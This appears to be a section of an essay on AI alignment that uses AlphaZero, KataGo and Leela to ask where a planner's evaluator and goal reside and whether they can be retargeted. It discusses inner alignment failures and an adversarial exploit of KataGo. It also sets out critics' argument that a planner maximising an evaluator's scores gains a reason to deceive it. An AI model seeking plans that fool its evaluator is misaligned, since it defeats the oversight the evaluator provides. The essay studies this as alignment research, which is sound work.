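In *The technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2026) describes a design closer to AlphaZero. He expects future general AI to work somewhat like the brain, with a reward function in human-written code and a learned value function that estimates how much reward a plan will bring. The reward function may fail to capture what the designers want, and the value function may fail to match the reward function. *What Values May an AI Learn?* emphasizes the value function and treats alignment as mainly about making it assign high values to outcomes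 people like.

### Four candidates for the evaluator

In an AlphaZero engine, "the evaluator" could mean any of four things.

| Candidate | Where it comes from | Can people read it? | What replacing it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule that scores finished games | Programmers wrote it | Yes, it is ordinary code | In play, only lines that reach the end of a game; in training, eventually everything the network learns |
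| The value head's estimate | Training on self-play results | The output, yes; the trunk's computation behind it, only partly | The scores of unfinished positions, immediately |
| The preferences in the policy | Training on the search's visit shares | The move probabilities, yes; the reasons for them, mostly no | Which lines the search tries first, or the whole choice if there is no search |
| The search | Programmers wrote it | Yes, it is ordinary code | How the engine combines the other three, and whether it seeks high or low values |

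The rule and the value head meet in the search's averages. If a share $q$ of the simulations through a move end in a finished game, the move's average value is

$$Q_a = q\,\bar{z} + (1-q)\,\bar{v}$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average of the exact results and $\bar{v}$ is the average of the value head's estimates in the other simulations. The policy doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects every term because it helps decide which lines the simulations follow.

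Suppose a programmer changes the rules so that stalemating the opponent counts as a win, but doesn't retrain the network. In an endgame where stalemate is White's best available result, the search runs 20 simulations of the right move. Two reach stalemate, and the other 18 stop at positions that the value head still rates as draws, so the move's average value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.10. If 150 of the first 200 simulations reach stalemate, the average rises to 0.75. But a search of 800 simulations from the opening practically never reaches the end of a game, so the new rule has no effect there, and the engine keeps playing towards endgames that were good under the old rule.

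The change has a much larger effect if the programmer makes it in the training code and runs self-play again. The value head then learns from the new results, and the policy learns from searches that use the new values. Both learned outputs therefore derive from the rule, although a trained engine seldom uses it directly until late in the game.

Byrnes faces a similar choice. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he distinguishes plans that edit an AI system's desires directly from plans that change the reward function behind them, and finds severe problems with both. One worry about direct edits is that the system keeps learning afterwards, which would be an especially acute problem in AlphaZero. If someone installed a new value head but continued self-play training under the old rule, the squared-error term in the loss would pull the new head back towards predicting the old results. The edit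 would last only if training stopped or the rule changed too.

### Does the value head contain the goal?

One could argue that the value head contains the engine's goal, because the engine chooses moves that lead to high values and the value head produces those values. If so, researchers have already located a planner's goal and might expect to find others in the same way.

A value of 0.8 is a forecast that, roughly, a player like this one scores well from such positions. A programmer could use the same value head in an engine that plays to lose, just by making the search prefer low values on the engine's own turns. The network's weights would be unchanged, though its forecasts would be less accurate because they come from games in which both sides tried to win. The value head estimates progress towards a goal that depends on the search's instruction to maximise and on the rule that makes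 1 stand for a win.

KataGo can confidently predict a win while an opponent is surrounding its ring of stones. In Byrnes's terms, this is an inner alignment failure, because the learned value no longer matches the reward the program will get. The simpler explanation for the error is that KataGo plays to win and misjudges these positions, not that it has acquired a goal of making rings.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss a very similar design, in which programmers write the search and train a model directly to predict the training objective. The advantage is that training favours accurate predictions, even where an inaccurate one would happen to produce good behaviour. They warn that the training data still don't determine what the model will predict in unfamiliar situations. KataGo's blind spot is a good example of this problem, even though winning at Go is about as well defined as an objective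 can be.

Alignment researchers have also argued over whether AlphaZero as a whole optimises its reward. Sceptics say that the value head may have learned to value something that correlated with winning in training, such as capturing pieces, and that a search guided by it would pursue that instead. Their opponents reply that a longer search fills the tree with actual game results, which outweigh the value head's errors. On this view, the network is only a cache of what the search would otherwise have to recompute.

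Both sides have a point, and the formula above shows where each applies. The rule determines a position's value when search is unlimited and $q$ approaches 1, but in a middlegame with a practical search budget, $q$ is close to 0 and the value comes from the learned estimate. The engine may thus pursue the rule's objective quite precisely a few moves from the end of the game and only an approximation of it thirty moves earlier. How these programs play suggests that the approximation is fairly good. Go programs that use this kind of search often give up territory when they are ahead to make the win safer, which makes sense if they are maximising the chance of winning rather than the margin.

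Even if the value head did contain the goal, that would be weak evidence about other planners, because AlphaZero's designers built the value head in. Its existence is not evidence about whether a network without such an output would form a separate evaluator by itself.

### What a new goal leaves unchanged

The policy complicates replacing a planner's goals because it has its own learned preferences. Hubinger and colleagues describe how training can reduce the computation a system has to do by giving it useful proxies in advance. Evolution, for example, gave people a liking for food and an aversion to pain, so a child doesn't have to work out how stubbing a toe might affect its chances of having descendants. T82's late preference for safe moves may be such a proxy, and replacing the value head would leave it in the policy.

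A commenter on Wentworth's post raised a more general version of this problem. A capable planner can't examine every possible plan, so even if it compares a million, most of the difficulty is in generating the right million. Retargeting the comparison wouldn't necessarily retarget the process that generates the plans. The commenter gave the example of A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that ranks partial routes by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. If the destination changes, the old estimates are wrong, so one has to replace them too.

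Wentworth replied that a system can have general methods for producing such estimates. In a maze, for instance, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to any destination. He also expects many useful heuristics to depend on the environment rather than the goal. People's flexibility is some evidence for this, since an employee can find housing for 13 guests one week and moderate an online debate the next. On this view, only the outermost call to the search needs a new target, and the search can keep setting its own subgoals.

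Another commenter considered changing Stockfish's goal to maximising the largest number of pawns it ever has on the board. The search procedure would still run, but the heuristics that speed it up by recognising winning moves would be little use. Someone would probably also have to recompute the whole endgame table, which stores the results of positions with few pieces.

Leela's T82 network has attention heads that follow the moves of knights, bishops and rooks. These should be useful for almost any goal in chess, because the pieces move the same way whatever the player wants. The policy's probabilities are much more specific to winning. For example, the policy might strongly favour giving up three pawns for a queen, and a program whose goal was to keep its pawns would waste much of its search on that exchange. The trunk probably contains both general and goal-specific computation, but the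 experiments on its layers all used ordinary chess, so they don't show how much of it would still be useful if the goal changed this drastically.

The case for calling the engine as a whole retargetable is much stronger. Its search accepts values from any function that maps positions to numbers, so developers can insert a new evaluator there. If the new evaluator is accurate, enough search can overcome the old policy's preferences. This takes extra computation, and commenters on Wentworth's proposal disagreed about how much such inefficiency would matter. One expected retargeted systems to lose out to specialised ones. Another thought that they could be inefficient and still good enough, provided that developers retargeted all the relevant systems.

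A new evaluator would go in the code around the network, though. Wentworth's proposal needs a place for it inside the learned system, and Jenner calls such a place a "goal slot". He thinks Leela's network is quite unlikely to have one, although his team didn't look for it. Any search the network has learned would probably rely on many chess-specific heuristics, and it could work without representing the objective of winning. The look-ahead experiments are compatible with this, because a network can represent the next few moves of a line without separately representing the line's goal.

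### When the planner looks for the evaluator's mistakes

Some critics object in principle to building a planner to maximize an evaluator's scores, because a plan that fools the evaluator serves that goal as well as a plan that deserves its score. They compare such a planner to a child who cares about a parent's judgement that they are working hard. Unlike a child who cares about working hard, this child has a reason to deceive the parent.

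A milder version of this problem arises even without any intention to deceive. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves that are all equally good, and the value head's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 30 estimates will be about 0.20 too high on average. With 1,000 candidates, the excess grows to about 0.32, so the more options a planner compares, the more it tends to overestimate the one it picks.

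Several things limit the damage in chess. The planner can propose only legal moves. If the search repeatedly visits an overrated move, it also evaluates the positions that follow, and their average value usually reveals the mistake. When a line reaches the end of the game, the rules determine the score, and no plan can distort it. This protection fails if the value head is wrong about a whole family of positions and the game ends beyond the reach of the search, as happens with KataGo's rings. The adversary in those games was searching for the weakness, but KataGo's own search still failed to correct it.

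A planner retargeted to "what the user intends" would have much less protection. There is no exact rule for deciding whether a finished plan served the user's intentions, so $q$ would be 0 throughout, and every score would come from a learned estimate. Byrnes expects a related difficulty for developers of brain-like AI, who will have a place in their code labelled "reward function" and won't know what to put there. AlphaZero's designers did not have this problem because the rules of chess define the result.

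The critics accept evaluation, but would prefer AI systems that plan more as people often do. People often compare a few plans by how good they seem, without searching for whatever plan would produce the strongest feeling of approval. AlphaZero's search is closer to the design the critics object to, and its success in chess owes a lot to the game's exact final score, which eventually exposes mistakes.

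### Systems trained without a value output

Some of these lessons also apply to networks without a designed value head. If a probe finds expected success in a language model's activations, researchers have found a forecast, but they would still need to show that the model chooses its outputs to raise that forecast. Replacing the function that scores options also doesn't remove the learned tendencies of whatever proposes them. Any system that learned to make proposals under an old goal could delay the effect of a new one, much as Leela's policy does. Extra computation can help if an outside search compares the proposals, but if the network acts on its first proposal, there is no later step where a new evaluator could change the choice.

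The component labelled as an agent's evaluator may matter little. Agents trained with PPO, for example, act without their critic after training, so any preferences they have are in the actor. Human preferences can similarly differ from reward. Someone may avoid heroin for life even though their brain's reward circuitry would respond strongly to it.

Whether a separate evaluator forms without being designed is much less certain. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when training would produce a network that searches internally. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of possible policies. Training has $P$ bits to spend. It can use $f(x)$ of them to build a search that contributes $x$ bits in each situation, and spreads the rest over $N$ situations that all need different behaviour. The total for each situation is

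$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose $P = 1000$ and a search takes 500 bits to build and contributes 20. With 10 situations, the network gets 100 bits per situation from training alone and 50 + 20 = 70 with the search, so fixed heuristics are better. With 100 situations, it gets 10 bits without the search and 5 + 20 = 25 with it. Varied environments therefore favour learned search, and chess is extremely varied. As Hubinger and colleagues say, the model makes strong simplifications, and it covers only whether a search would form. A network could learn a search whose objective was mixed in with its heuristics, as Jenner expects of Leela.

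AlphaZero isn't a clean test of the model either. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a hand-written search reduces the benefit of learning another one inside the network. But AlphaZero trains its policy head to reproduce the search's choices in a single pass, which could make the network more likely to learn parts of the search. Neither effect would apply to a network trained without an outside search.

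Networks trained only to choose actions provide the closest evidence on whether evaluation can develop without a value target. The small Go network trained on human moves seems to encode territory, and Garcin and colleagues found information about future reward in PPO actors with separate critics. Networks can therefore learn information useful for evaluation without a value target of their own. Neither finding shows that the network combines this information into a single score, uses that score to compare its options, or would pursue a different goal if someone edited the score.
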